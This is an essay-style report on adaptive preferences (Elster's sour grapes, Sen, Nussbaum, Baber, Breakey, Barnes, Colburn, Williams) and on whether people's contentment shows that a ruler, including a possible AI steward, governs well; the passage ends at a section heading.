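# Adaptive preferences and what people's satisfaction shows about their ruler

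## What adaptive preferences are and why they matter in judging a ruler

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach. Philosophers and economists have argued over such preferences since the early 1980s, largely because much of modern ethics and economics judges policies and societies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If people want less when they have fewer options, a bad situation can score well by that standard. The same problem arises when someone defends a government, or any other authority, by pointing out that the people under it are content.

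The standard illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps for a bunch of grapes, cannot reach it, and walks off remarking that the grapes were sour anyway. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, turned the fable against utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that best satisfies people's wants overall. On that view the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from the grapes, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure that he could not have them. Elster therefore asked why wants should settle what is just when the lack of options may have shaped the wants. To justify the fox's exclusion by his indifference is to argue in a circle, because the exclusion produced the indifference. (Elster had an unconscious process in mind, a drive to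 escape frustration, and not a decision to want less.)

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen did not believe that such a person is doing well just because he is happy. He also argued that people whom society has treated badly often lack the courage to want what luckier people confidently want, so when they don't want something, the reason may be only that they have no hope of getting it. Sen still thought happiness and desire were informative. He considered happiness valuable in itself, though not the only thing of value, and he allowed that people's desires are some evidence of what they value. But he argued that the evidence is systematically biased against the worst off.

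Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument about women in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*. She writes that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can deform women's choices and even their wishes. She opens with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", in which a doctor is upset to find the women's quarters of a house filthy, because he assumes that the women suffer there constantly. The wife writes that he was wrong about the suffering, because to people with low self-regard "neglect does not seem unjust, and so it does not cause ...". But the rooms were still filthy, and anyone who had asked only about her feelings would not have learned that.

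Elster and Sen do not mean quite the same thing by adaptation. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns points out that Elster's notion concerns only a mental process and does not refer to an objective idea of well-being, whereas writers who follow Sen worry about deprived people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. Under the definition given above, a preference is adaptive if the missing options explain it, whether or not it is also bad for the person.

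### From contentment to good rule

In this report, a ruler is any person, body or AI system with lasting power over people's options and information, such as a national government, a prison administration or the legal guardian of a disabled adult. A steward is a ruler that claims to govern for the good of those it governs. An AI system that decides who gets housing or medical care, or what news people see, could be a steward. Defenders of any of these rulers can argue that since people are satisfied, the ruler governs well.

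That argument contains two inferences, one from people's reports to how their lives are going and one from how their lives are going to what the ruler did.

Sen's contented poor man and Tagore's wife report satisfaction with lives that are not good. Reported satisfaction can also fall when a life improves, and Sen gives a small formal case of this. A person always prefers one bundle of goods, B, to another, A, but gets less satisfaction from everything in a later period than in an earlier one. As an illustration, suppose that B would give her 8 units of satisfaction and A 7 in the earlier period, and that B would give her 5 and A 4 in the later one. If she has A first and then B, her satisfaction drops from 7 to 5, although she ranks B above A in both periods. A ruler who supplied the better bundle would look worse in a survey.

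In research on American soldiers published in 1949, Samuel Stouffer found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotion had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggested another explanation, that once promotion became common enough and followed general enough rules, soldiers who had stopped wanting it began to want it again. On either account, better prospects went together with lower satisfaction.

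Elster developed the point with a thought experiment about the Industrial Revolution. People in a pre-industrial society prefer it to any industrial one. After industrialisation, they prefer the new society to the old and would like a richer one still, but they are less satisfied in total because their wants have grown faster than their means. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to call the change a mistake. One who uses only preference rankings can't reach a verdict, because the old wants favour the old society and the new wants favour the new. Elster rejected the first result and thought the second was no help to anyone who has to decide. He argued that a gain in autonomy, meaning here that scarcity no longer dictates what people want, must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He conceded that some of the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations rather than higher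 wants, and that a utilitarian could reasonably discount that part. The example shows that falling satisfaction doesn't prove misrule, but it can't show that British workers actually became less happy, because Elster stipulated the fall.

Even if people reported perfectly accurately how their lives were going, those reports would not be enough to judge their ruler's conduct. Lives may go well because of good harvests, a high oil price, money from relatives abroad or schools that a previous government built, and they may go badly under a competent ruler in a drought. Families and religious congregations can also support people whose ruler only harms them. Judging the ruler's conduct requires comparing how people's lives are going with how they would have gone had the ruler used the same power differently. Contentment by itself is evidence only of how their lives are going, and people who have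 never seen another ruler govern may have little idea how their lives would have gone otherwise.

Nussbaum reports a case in which both inferences would have misled an observer. She talked with malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had apparently felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong. Their discontent then rose sharply. Her account of their earlier attitude comes from conversations after the programme, so it is weaker evidence than a survey taken before and after would be. If it is accurate, such a survey would have made the government look worse because of one of the more useful things it did.

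### Three things people report on

An interviewer may ask people whether they are satisfied with their life as a whole, with a particular condition such as water, pay or schooling, or with their ruler, and the answers may differ. A woman may be happy with her life because of her children and her faith, detest the water supply, and still approve of the government because she blames a local contractor for the pipes. Nussbaum's interviewees were protesting to their local government about water and electricity, yet they were pleased with what the programme had done and would not have chosen to go back.

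Life satisfaction is the broadest kind of report and the furthest from the ruler's conduct, since it also reflects marriage, health, temperament and other things no government controls. Satisfaction with particular conditions is closer to what a ruler provides, but it is open to the fox's problem in its plainest form, because a person can stop minding bad water as the fox stopped minding about the grapes. Approval of the ruler is less direct evidence than it looks, because people who give it have already drawn their own conclusions about the ruler's conduct from their lives, using whatever information they have, and the ruler may control much of that information. Approval can also result from the ruler's power. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, notes that subjects may come to glorify their rulers because they have submitted to them, in which case their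 admiration does not explain or justify the submission.

### Five reasons for saying "satisfied"

The simplest reason a person might say she is satisfied with her ruler is that conditions are good. She has what she would want even if she had many options, and she is as satisfied as she says.

She may instead know that better options exist, or once did, and no longer want them. Sen points out that a person can also learn to be happy without something she still values. Survey designers who ask what she values might therefore find a loss that they would miss by asking only how satisfied she is.

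A different possibility is that her wants are unchanged but her standard for what counts as "satisfied" has moved. Fabian et al. (2024) interviewed 100 UK residents at length about how they choose a number on a life-satisfaction scale. The answers broadly supported the use of such scales, but many respondents never used the top of the scale, and major shocks appeared to change what its points meant to them. This small study in one country can show that such changes happen, but not how often they happen elsewhere. For example, a migrant who moves to a richer country might rate her life six out of ten both before and after. Her life has improved, but her scale has stretched because she has seen how much better a life can be. Asked directly whether she is more satisfied than she was at home, she would say yes. After a disaster the scale may shift in the other direction, so a person might still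 answer six even though her life has become worse.

She may also not know of any alternative, or may know of one but not what living with it would be like. The fox, by contrast, had seen the grapes. The women in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum writes, knew no other way to live, so their earlier contentment probably came at least as much from ignorance as from giving up on things they had once wanted. New information can quickly undo this kind of contentment. It may have much less effect on someone who knew the facts and gave up hope long ago.

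Finally, she may not mean it, because she fears punishment, hopes for a favour or wants to be polite to the interviewer. A ruler who wants honest answers can reduce such lies, for example by making answers anonymous, but this would not solve the problem of adaptive preferences, because people with adaptive preferences mean what they say. The term "satisfaction report" therefore covers only sincere statements of contentment with one's life, conditions or ruler. "Adapted contentment" is a narrower term for satisfaction that exists because wants or standards have shrunk to fit the conditions.

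All five reasons produce the same answer on a survey, and several may apply to the same person. Outside observers can be too quick to settle on adaptation as the explanation. Robeyns, drawing on the philosopher Serene Khader, lists three mistakes: taking an obstacle in people's circumstances for a feature of their psychology, overlooking a trade-off they have made between different parts of their well-being, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, a man who stays in a badly paid job to live near his ailing mother may have weighed the alternatives carefully. If so, an observer who discounts his contentment has misread him.

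### Four positions on when contentment counts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few people defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a life go well. That leaves open which sincere reports to discount, and why. Some philosophers would mostly believe what people say about their own lives, and Dale Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues against treating adaptive preferences as a reason to revise our theories of what is good or just. Others, including Elster, use a formation test, examining how a preference came about. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, addresses the related question of when acting on an adaptive preference is less than fully autonomous. Those who favour a counterfactual test ask what the person would want with other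 options, information or upbringing. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, is close to them in judging the options a person had rather than the one she came to prefer. Nussbaum and Khader use a flourishing test, comparing a person's life with a standard for a good life that does not depend on her current satisfaction.

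## The case for believing people who say they are content

Philosophers who mostly believe satisfaction reports argue that "adaptive" has become an easy way to dismiss what poor, disabled or subordinated people say about themselves. They do not deny that poverty and oppression are real, or that some people make peace with both. Their defenses of such people sometimes conflict. Some hold that these people's wants never shrank, while others accept that they shrank and argue that this was wise.

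### Sensible choices among bad options

H. E. Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) re-examines the Indian women whose stories Nussbaum tells. One of them, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln for less than men earned for lighter work, with no prospect of promotion, and did not complain. Nussbaum thought Jayamma seemed to have no sense that she was being wronged. Baber thinks Jayamma had seen how life went for others in her position and concluded that protest would get her nowhere. Since nobody was offering her a better job, Baber argues, she could only choose whether to do the one she had calmly or angrily, and she preferred to do it calmly.

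Baber's argument depends on separating preference from desire. Desire, as Nussbaum and Elster seem to her to use the word, is a felt craving that causes frustration when it goes unmet. A preference is a disposition to choose. A person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due thought and with the relevant information. Baber uses her own diet as an example. She has lost her craving for cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but if cheese stopped making her fat she would go back to it. Her craving has gone, but her preference has not. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

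1. People prefer what they would choose if it were available and they knew enough about it.
2. When people have good reason to think that something better is out of reach, it is sensible to stop craving it.
3. The women in Nussbaum's stories took the better option once they believed that they could have it.
4. So they had preferred it all along, and their earlier calm was a sensible response to having few options.

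The best evidence that the women took better options is the story of Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she expected to end up begging in the street if she left. She wanted a home without beatings, but preferred a home with them to no home. Custom gave her good reason to expect this, but she was wrong. Her family took her back, and she left him. Baber reads the events in Andhra Pradesh the same way, arguing that the women there demanded clean water once they learned they could get it.

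Baber admits that preferences sometimes change under pressure. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, hostages grew attached to the robbers, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with them. She later said that her values had changed. Baber thinks that such changes are rare, and that the hostages differ from Nussbaum's women because the hostages did not jump at the chance to escape. She adds that poor people may hesitate over a real improvement at first, because they have learned from experience to doubt such offers.

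The evidence for all this is thin. Vasanti's story is striking because her life changed, and a woman who had turned down a better life would probably not have appeared in the literature as an example of progress. As Baber tells it, Jayamma never had the chance of a better job, so nobody knows whether she would have taken one. Baber objects that Nussbaum is speculating about how Jayamma thinks of her rights, but Baber is also speculating when she says that Jayamma would have eagerly taken a better job.

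Even if Baber is right about every one of these women, she has not shown that we should rely on reports of satisfaction, because on her account a person can truthfully say that she feels no frustration and still prefer a quite different life. Baber is also wary of questionnaires. In one survey that she cites, 96 per cent of Rwandan women agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many women who gave such answers were describing the local rules, not their own opinion. In Nigeria the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and Baber takes falls like this as a sign that women had learned of other ways to live. But the percentages would also have fallen if the women's values had changed.

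### When it is wise to want less

Baber's argument does not cover people whose preferences really have shrunk. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Hugh Breakey argues that such a change can be wise. He thinks that critics have lumped together several responses to not getting what one wants. A person may go on wanting the thing but come to believe that the want is wicked. She may stop treating her wants as reasons to act, because nothing she does helps or because others have taught her that her happiness does not count. Breakey calls this resignation, and resigned people are unhappy. She may persuade herself, as the fox did, that the thing was never worth having, or work up a disgust for it that vanishes as soon as she can have it. Or she may stop wanting it because wanting it was making her miserable. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and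 Epicureans, ancient philosophers who thought it unwise to hold wants one is unlikely to fulfil.

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, and mainly on grounds of happiness. He argues that people have good reason to pursue their own happiness, and that hopeless wants make them unhappy through disappointment, anxiety over things other people control, the discomfort of craving, and effort taken away from other aims. He concludes that a person who sheds such a want acts rationally and that her new preferences deserve respect. He adds an argument about freedom from the Stoic Epictetus, who held that anyone able to grant or refuse what a person wants is that person's master. Someone who stops wanting it escapes the master's power.

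Elster had made an exception for people who deliberately reshape their own wants, which he called character planning, but he thought few people do it. Breakey replies that ordinary people do a milder version all the time, for example when someone burns old photographs of a former lover and tells himself to get over it.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner sets aside how a preference began. On his test, as Breakey restates it, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and giving it up would be a real loss to her. The ugly history of her preference gives nobody a reason to stop her playing. The argument is that a preference gives a person genuine reasons if she would endorse it on reflection,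 and that many adapted preferences meet this condition because most people would endorse a preference that makes them happier.

Breakey expects the test to exclude adaptations that rest on ignorance. Epictetus described girls who, from the age of fourteen, put all their hopes in pleasing men. Breakey suggests that they did not know what else could make them happy, or how short-lived this kind of happiness can be, and so would not have endorsed their preference on reflection. But a girl who reflects using only the facts her household has given her may well endorse it.

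Dorsey goes further than Bruckner, arguing that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are troubling. Ordinary cases make his argument plausible. Nussbaum herself thinks people do well to drop the childhood wish to fly or to be the best opera singer in the world, and nobody distrusts their later wishes as a result. If adaptation alone made a preference suspect, these later wishes would be suspect too. So whatever is wrong when a malnourished woman is content must be something other than adaptation, such as the malnutrition.

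This is a good argument against treating adaptation as a moral defect, but a weaker one against treating it as a source of error. People do nothing wrong by adjusting to their conditions, but if their satisfaction always returns to the same level, it can't show whether those conditions have improved or worsened.

Baber and Breakey also disagree about Vasanti. Breakey thinks Vasanti was resigned, because she hated the abuse but had learned to accept it as part of a woman's lot. Baber thinks Vasanti had weighed her chances if she left. If Baber is right, Vasanti needed somewhere to go, but if Breakey is right, she might have stayed even with somewhere to go, because she thought her suffering did not matter. She left once her family took her in, which fits Baber's reading better, though a resigned woman might also leave if her relatives showed her that she did matter.

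### What disabled people say about their lives

Much of the recent dispute concerns disabled people who say they are happy and would not want to lose their disability. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to critics who attribute such statements to adaptation. Jason Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, explains and tests her argument.

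Barnes points out that an observer could tell a gay man that he only thinks he is happy because he has adapted to being gay, or tell a woman the same about being female. Those explanations are plainly bad, so the same kind of explanation of a disabled person's happiness can't be good just because of its form. Barnes also argues that the reasoning is circular. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense only if it is for something that one should not prefer. Anyone who applies the label to a happy disabled person has therefore already assumed that disability is bad, which the disabled person denies.

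Marsh replies that a sceptic can reject the parallel because she thinks that being gay or female is no misfortune, and she uses the explanation only where she believes there is a misfortune to adapt to. This is fair, but it concedes that her argument depends on her belief that disability is a misfortune. Adaptation may explain why happy disabled people disagree with her, but it gives her no reason to think that they are wrong.

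Barnes also borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word too little credit. Marsh agrees that disabled people suffer this, and asks which of their statements others ought to believe. When a deaf woman says she values being deaf, she is reporting her own attitude, and a stranger who imagines her life as a nightmare has no good grounds for contradicting her. She has less authority when she says deafness has not made her worse off, because she is comparing her life with one she may never have lived. Marsh applies the same standard to himself. He feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he has never practised law or been to Australia, and he admits that he probably doesn't know. Statements about disabled people in general carry the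 least authority, since disabled people disagree with one another. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, for instance, writes that his disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all stigma disappeared.

Marsh still favors trusting people who say they are happy. People who doubt a happy disabled person often cite general human tendencies to look on the bright side and get used to misfortune. But the doubter has also lost things and got used to the loss, so if these tendencies discredit the disabled person's report, they should also shake her confidence in her own. Marsh adds that wrongly doubting people hurts and disrespects them, which is a reason for caution when the matter is uncertain. Neither argument shows that the reports are accurate, and a doubter could consistently distrust everyone's reports, including her own.

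### The record of outside judges

These arguments are stronger when one asks who would judge people's lives if their own word did not count. In her later book *The Minority Body*, which Marsh quotes, Barnes writes that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. Europeans in the 1200s, she adds, would probably have thought the same about being female and being male. In both cases the people who passed judgement also held power over those they judged, and the verdict could be convenient. A husband who thought women incapable of managing money had a reason to keep control of it. The general argument against paternalism, meaning here the overriding of someone's own view of her good for her own sake, has this form:

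1. When a person and an outsider disagree about whether her life is good for her, others have to decide whom to believe.
2. She usually knows more about her life than the outsider does, and she bears more of the cost if they decide wrongly.
3. Outsiders have often been wrong about people unlike themselves, and sometimes to their own advantage.
4. So, without specific evidence that she is mistaken, others should believe her.

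Baber, who writes that her own life has been tough, is outraged by privileged reformers who suppose that women like her have deformed preferences. She thinks poor women need money, along with the roads, electricity and policing that would let them use it well.

The argument supports only a presumption in favor of believing people, and those who accept it still make exceptions. Barnes seems willing to discount what hostages with Stockholm syndrome say, because there is independent evidence that their condition makes them unreliable. Marsh offers a harder case, a hermit who wants no company and says he is missing nothing. Many people doubt him, though they would struggle to say why and outsiders have misjudged minorities like his before. Outsiders' bad record also does not show that insiders are accurate, since both may be unreliable even if insiders are less so.

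### What a ruler can take from a sincere report

Even if all of these arguments succeed, they give little support to rulers who cite people's contentment in their own defence. That defence requires people to be good judges of how they are ruled, and the arguments address only whether people are good judges of their own ends.

Vasanti chose to stay with her husband and, given what she believed, chose well, but it would be absurd for him to offer her choice as proof that he was a good husband. The same holds for rulers, because people can accept the terms they are given without approving of whoever set them. Suppose a woman ranks four possible lives, A to D, from best to worst. One ruler leaves all four open to her, and she chooses A. Another closes off A and B, and she chooses C. Each time she takes the best life available and, if she is like Jayamma and sees no point in fretting over what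 she can't have, she may be calm under both rulers. So an observer can't tell from her choice or her calm which ruler she lives under. The observer has to find out which lives the ruler closed off, and she may not know this herself.

Breakey accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks an adapted preference should count in deciding what others may do to the person who holds it, but not in deciding how to distribute resources and opportunities. A woman might stop wanting a career because no employer in her country would hire her. Her preference is a good reason not to push her into a job. But her circumstances made it rational, and her daughter's may be different, so it is no reason to keep her daughter out of work. A government that closed its training colleges because older women said they did not want careers would be using their reports as evidence about other people's lives.

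Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what justice owes her. A person can have the second kind without being irrational. In a case of Sen's that Begon discusses, researchers asked widows and widowers in India about their health in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5 per cent of the widowers, although the widows suffered more malnutrition. A widow who went hungry to feed her children may have acted on priorities she would defend, but a government that sent the doctors to the men because more men complained would still have treated her unjustly.

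Marsh's doubts about comparisons apply to rulers too, because judging a ruler requires comparing people's lives with how they would otherwise have gone. People who have lived under two governments are better able to make that comparison, much as a person who has lost her hearing can say more about the difference between hearing and deafness than a person born deaf.

Defenders of satisfaction reports could accept most of this. Baber thinks that women like Jayamma are badly off because unjust institutions keep them from getting what they prefer, and she never took Jayamma's calm for approval of the kiln's owner. Barnes could reply that believing disabled people is often more of a threat to rulers than dismissing them. A woman who says that using a wheelchair is no misfortune, and that the trouble is stairs and prejudice, is criticizing whoever writes the building regulations, while an observer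 who blames her difficulties on her legs excuses the regulators.

Breakey could say that when people have made themselves content in hard conditions, they deserve the credit rather than their ruler. He does think rulers can help by keeping the law stable and predictable, which lets people form accurate expectations and fit their wants to them, but harsh laws can also be predictable.

The defenders are harder to answer when people say outright that they approve of their government. A critic who ignores this political judgement because the people are poor or badly educated looks guilty of paternalism on a larger scale. If people have thought the matter over and stand by their view, Bruckner's test appears to protect it. Their opinion should certainly count equally with anyone else's in a vote. But a sincere opinion may still rest on poor information. The case against paternalism relied on the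 premise that a person knows more about her own life than an outsider does. She need not know more about her ruler, and if the ruler decides what news reaches her, a foreign journalist may know a good deal more.

The presumption in favour of believing people also applies when they complain. A government that cites the earlier calm of the women of Andhra Pradesh, arguing that people know their own lives best, must also accept their later anger.

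## Tests of how a preference was formed, and by whom

When a government cites its people's calm in its favor and a critic is unconvinced, they often disagree about what caused the calm. Philosophers have proposed two kinds of test of how a preference was formed. One concerns what happened in the person's mind as the preference developed. The other concerns who arranged the conditions, and in particular whether it was the ruler the person now approves of. A preference can pass one and fail the other, because people can deceive themselves without anyone's help, and a ruler can shape people's views openly.

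### Sour grapes and character planning

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls the fox's change of mind adaptive preference formation, and he thinks it happens "behind the back" of the person. The drive to escape frustration lowers her opinion of what she can't have, and she stops wanting it. The fox notices only the result, and believes he has learned something about the grapes.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) points out that when the fox can't reach the grapes, he has a reason to hope they are sour but no evidence that they are. Enoch compares the fox to someone who takes money to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even. The money is a reason to have the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. People can form opinions of a ruler in the same way. A man who can't leave his country and finds it exhausting to hate the president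 may come to think that the president isn't so bad. He means it and feels better for it, but his new opinion isn't based on anything the president did.

Elster contrasts this with character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own wants. A runner whose knees have given out might join a swimming club and, after a year or two, prefer swimming even to running. Elster thinks she may be fully autonomous, unlike the fox. He also thinks that adaptation tends to go further than the situation requires, and that it usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, while planning usually raises their opinion of what is available.

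Elster needs an account of autonomy to explain why adaptation is worse. In *The Market and the Forum*, he treats autonomy as a matter of how people came by a preference, whatever its content, so someone who follows a kind custom only because her neighbours do may want something admirable without wanting it autonomously. He lists several influences that undermine autonomy. People adapt to what is possible, to what others do or to what they have always done, and some want a thing merely because it is new or because others don't want it. In all these cases, he says, the source of the change lies outside the person. But he admits that he cannot define autonomy directly, and in *Sour Grapes* he settles for calling it whatever remains after removing the preferences these influences produced.

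Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replies that Elster's account is circular. Elster holds that adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, but he explains autonomy partly as the absence of adaptation. Colburn agrees with him that the fox and the swimmer differ, and looks for a principled way to distinguish them.

### Three ways to separate the fox from the swimmer

Colburn finds three proposals in Elster's writing for distinguishing adaptation from character planning, and rejects each. Elster sometimes describes adaptation as a purely causal process and planning as something people engineer. But the swimmer's decision has causes too. Having causes therefore can't be what sets the fox apart, unless people who plan their characters escape ordinary causation, which Elster never argues.

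A more natural proposal is that the fox's preference changed unconsciously and the swimmer's consciously. Colburn objects that people form most of their preferences without noticing. Hardly anyone sets out to become hungry before lunch or sleepy at night. If an unconscious origin were enough to make a preference suspect, the wish to eat or sleep would nearly always be suspect.

Colburn spends the most time on Elster's remark that drives shape the fox's preferences and meta-preferences shape the planner's. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin built an influential account of autonomy on this idea. On his view, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's wants and accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

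Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife is a problem for the third proposal. The wife does not want to wash the dishes, but her upbringing has given her a strong wish to have no disobedient wants, and that wish may suppress her dislike of washing the dishes without her noticing. On this proposal she counts as planning her character, although she has planned nothing. Friedman thinks that she would be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike and questioned her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that the wish may itself be a case of sour grapes, if she came to value obedience because her society had little to offer an independent-minded woman. The proposal is also wrong about someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. She is plainly planning, but the proposal implies that she is not, because she acts on a drive.

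Subjects can want to be loyal as well as being loyal, and a ruler who taught them to admire loyalty may have produced both. A defender of the ruler who points out that people endorse their loyalty when they reflect on it may therefore be citing an attitude the ruler created.

### Covert influence

Colburn's own proposal starts from a fuller account of autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be free of influences that would make it misleading to say that she is the one deciding.

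A person's preference is covertly influenced when its explanation is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience buys ice cream in the interval. The viewers think they want it because it is delicious. None of them could sincerely say "I want ice cream only because of some frames I didn't see" and go on wanting it in the same way. Crisp makes a similar point about a cosmetics brand whose advertising plays on an unconscious desire for adventure. Customers would laugh at an advertisement that simply told them to buy the make-up if they felt adventurous.

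People are usually unaware of the bodily processes that make them hungry, but hunger doesn't depend on this ignorance, since a biologist who understands those processes still gets hungry. The swimmer also knows why she likes swimming and still likes it. But the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that his only ground for believing it was that he couldn't reach them. On this account, adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is, though a planner may use covert means. Colburn allows that someone who had failed to change her tastes might turn to an expert in covert persuasion. Voters might similarly choose to fund an anti-smoking campaign that influences them in ways they don't notice.

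Colburn also describes how covert influence appears to other people. Normally, other people's explanations of what a person does include her own reasons. If a man says he plays the harp because he thinks playing it well is worthwhile, someone who knows him will say much the same. But when someone has been brainwashed into a cult, other people explain her devotion without relying on her claim to have seen the light.

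His criterion suggests that an interviewer could tell the person why she has the preference and see whether it survives. Crisp's discussion of the cinema shows that the result needs careful interpretation. A viewer who learns about the hidden frames may lose the desire, keep it because she realises that she likes ice cream anyway, or go on feeling a craving that she now regards as an intrusion. The preference survives in the sense that matters only in the second case, where she has reasons of her own for it.

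Jayamma, the brick worker, would probably pass this test if Baber is right about her. If an interviewer told her that she is calm about her pay because nobody will ever offer her a better job, she would agree and stay calm. Had she instead persuaded herself that women deserve lower pay, the same explanation might upset her.

The test has limits even when the interviewer has the right explanation and the person believes it. A preference that survives may still have come from covert influence, as it did for the viewer who decides that she likes ice cream anyway. Passing the test is therefore some evidence about the report she gives afterwards, but little evidence about the one she gave before. A preference can also collapse for reasons unrelated to covert influence, as when someone stops liking a song after remembering that she first heard it with a man she now dislikes.

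Colburn claims that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. The philosopher David Zimmerman, whom he cites, worries about people who respond to someone drastically cutting their options by consciously setting out to extinguish any desire that makes them unhappy. A long-term prisoner who does this knows exactly what he is doing and why, so an interviewer who explained it to him would change nothing. Colburn replies that such planning can, but need not, support a person's autonomy if he would endorse the character he is aiming for. But the prisoner might well endorse it, and his contentment would still not count in the prison's favor.

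John Christman's historical condition, from *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), closely resembles Colburn's test. As Enoch summarises it, a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Someone whose love of order comes from years of brutal drill can fail this condition even if nobody hid anything from him, because reflecting on the drill may appal him. But the condition leaves the verdict to the person, which Enoch thinks is a fatal weakness in cases of deep oppression. He imagines a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and who endorses doing so however long she reflects. Christman has to call her autonomous, and Enoch reports that Christman accepts in later work that oppression and autonomy are compatible.

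### When the ruler produced the acceptance

The tests so far would treat a ruler's influence like anyone else's. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher, thought it mattered a great deal whether a power had itself produced people's acceptance of it. In an essay in his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argues that a state which claims authority over people, and does not merely overpower them, owes each of them a justification. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, the people they had enslaved, as enemies, and at least for a time Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war against them on taking office. They claimed no authority over the Helots and offered them no justification. Most states do claim that their subjects would be wrong to resist, and such a state can't justify itself just by pointing out that it is stronger.

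A state could easily meet this demand if it only had to get its subjects to accept its story, since, as Williams notes, coercive power can drill people into accepting it. He therefore adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification of some power "does not count" if it was "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". His easy case is women or members of a subordinate race who accept stories that supposedly explain why they belong at the bottom.

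The principle disqualifies only one kind of evidence in a ruler's favor, and he may have other and better arguments. A state that drilled its citizens into admiring its courts may in fact have good courts, but nobody can cite the admiration as proof. Williams also confines the principle to coercive power, and he concedes that the hard part is deciding when such a power has "produced" an acceptance in the relevant sense.

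In his earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams asked whether people would give up the story if they understood how they had come to believe it. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes Williams's question differently, as whether people would still have accepted their rulers without being subject to force. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a man's parents would have taught him to revere the king even if the king had had no soldiers. He would have accepted the king without force, but he might still stop accepting him if he learned that an earlier king's priests had made up the story his parents told him.

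Williams's question is close to Raymond Geuss's account of ideology in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who criticized ideology. Geuss writes that a set of beliefs can be ideological because it contains a characteristic kind of mistake, because it props up an unjust arrangement, or because people came to hold it in an objectionable way. On the account he develops from the Frankfurt School, beliefs are ideological when people could have acquired them only under coercion and would give them up if they knew this. The coercion may be partly their own doing, because people who believe that an institution is legitimate help to keep it going, and the institution then limits what they can say and find out.

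Geuss's version is less paternalistic than declaring poor people's beliefs false, which puts the observer's judgement in place of theirs. The observer instead tells them how they came to hold the beliefs, and they decide whether to keep them. Geuss's version also avoids the mistake of treating a bad origin as proof that a belief is false, since a person can learn something true from a liar.

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) argues that the critical theory principle is in tension with the rest of Williams's theory. Williams wanted to draw his standards from politics itself, above all from the difference between ruling people and dominating them. Aytac argues that the principle tests whether people could still accept a justification after reflection, which isn't strictly tied to whether anyone dominates them. For example, a government might respect everyone's rights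 and still owe some of its popularity to a flattering national history that people would stop believing if they examined it. If Aytac is right, acceptance that fails the test is weak evidence for the ruler but doesn't prove domination.

### Injustice in a preference's history

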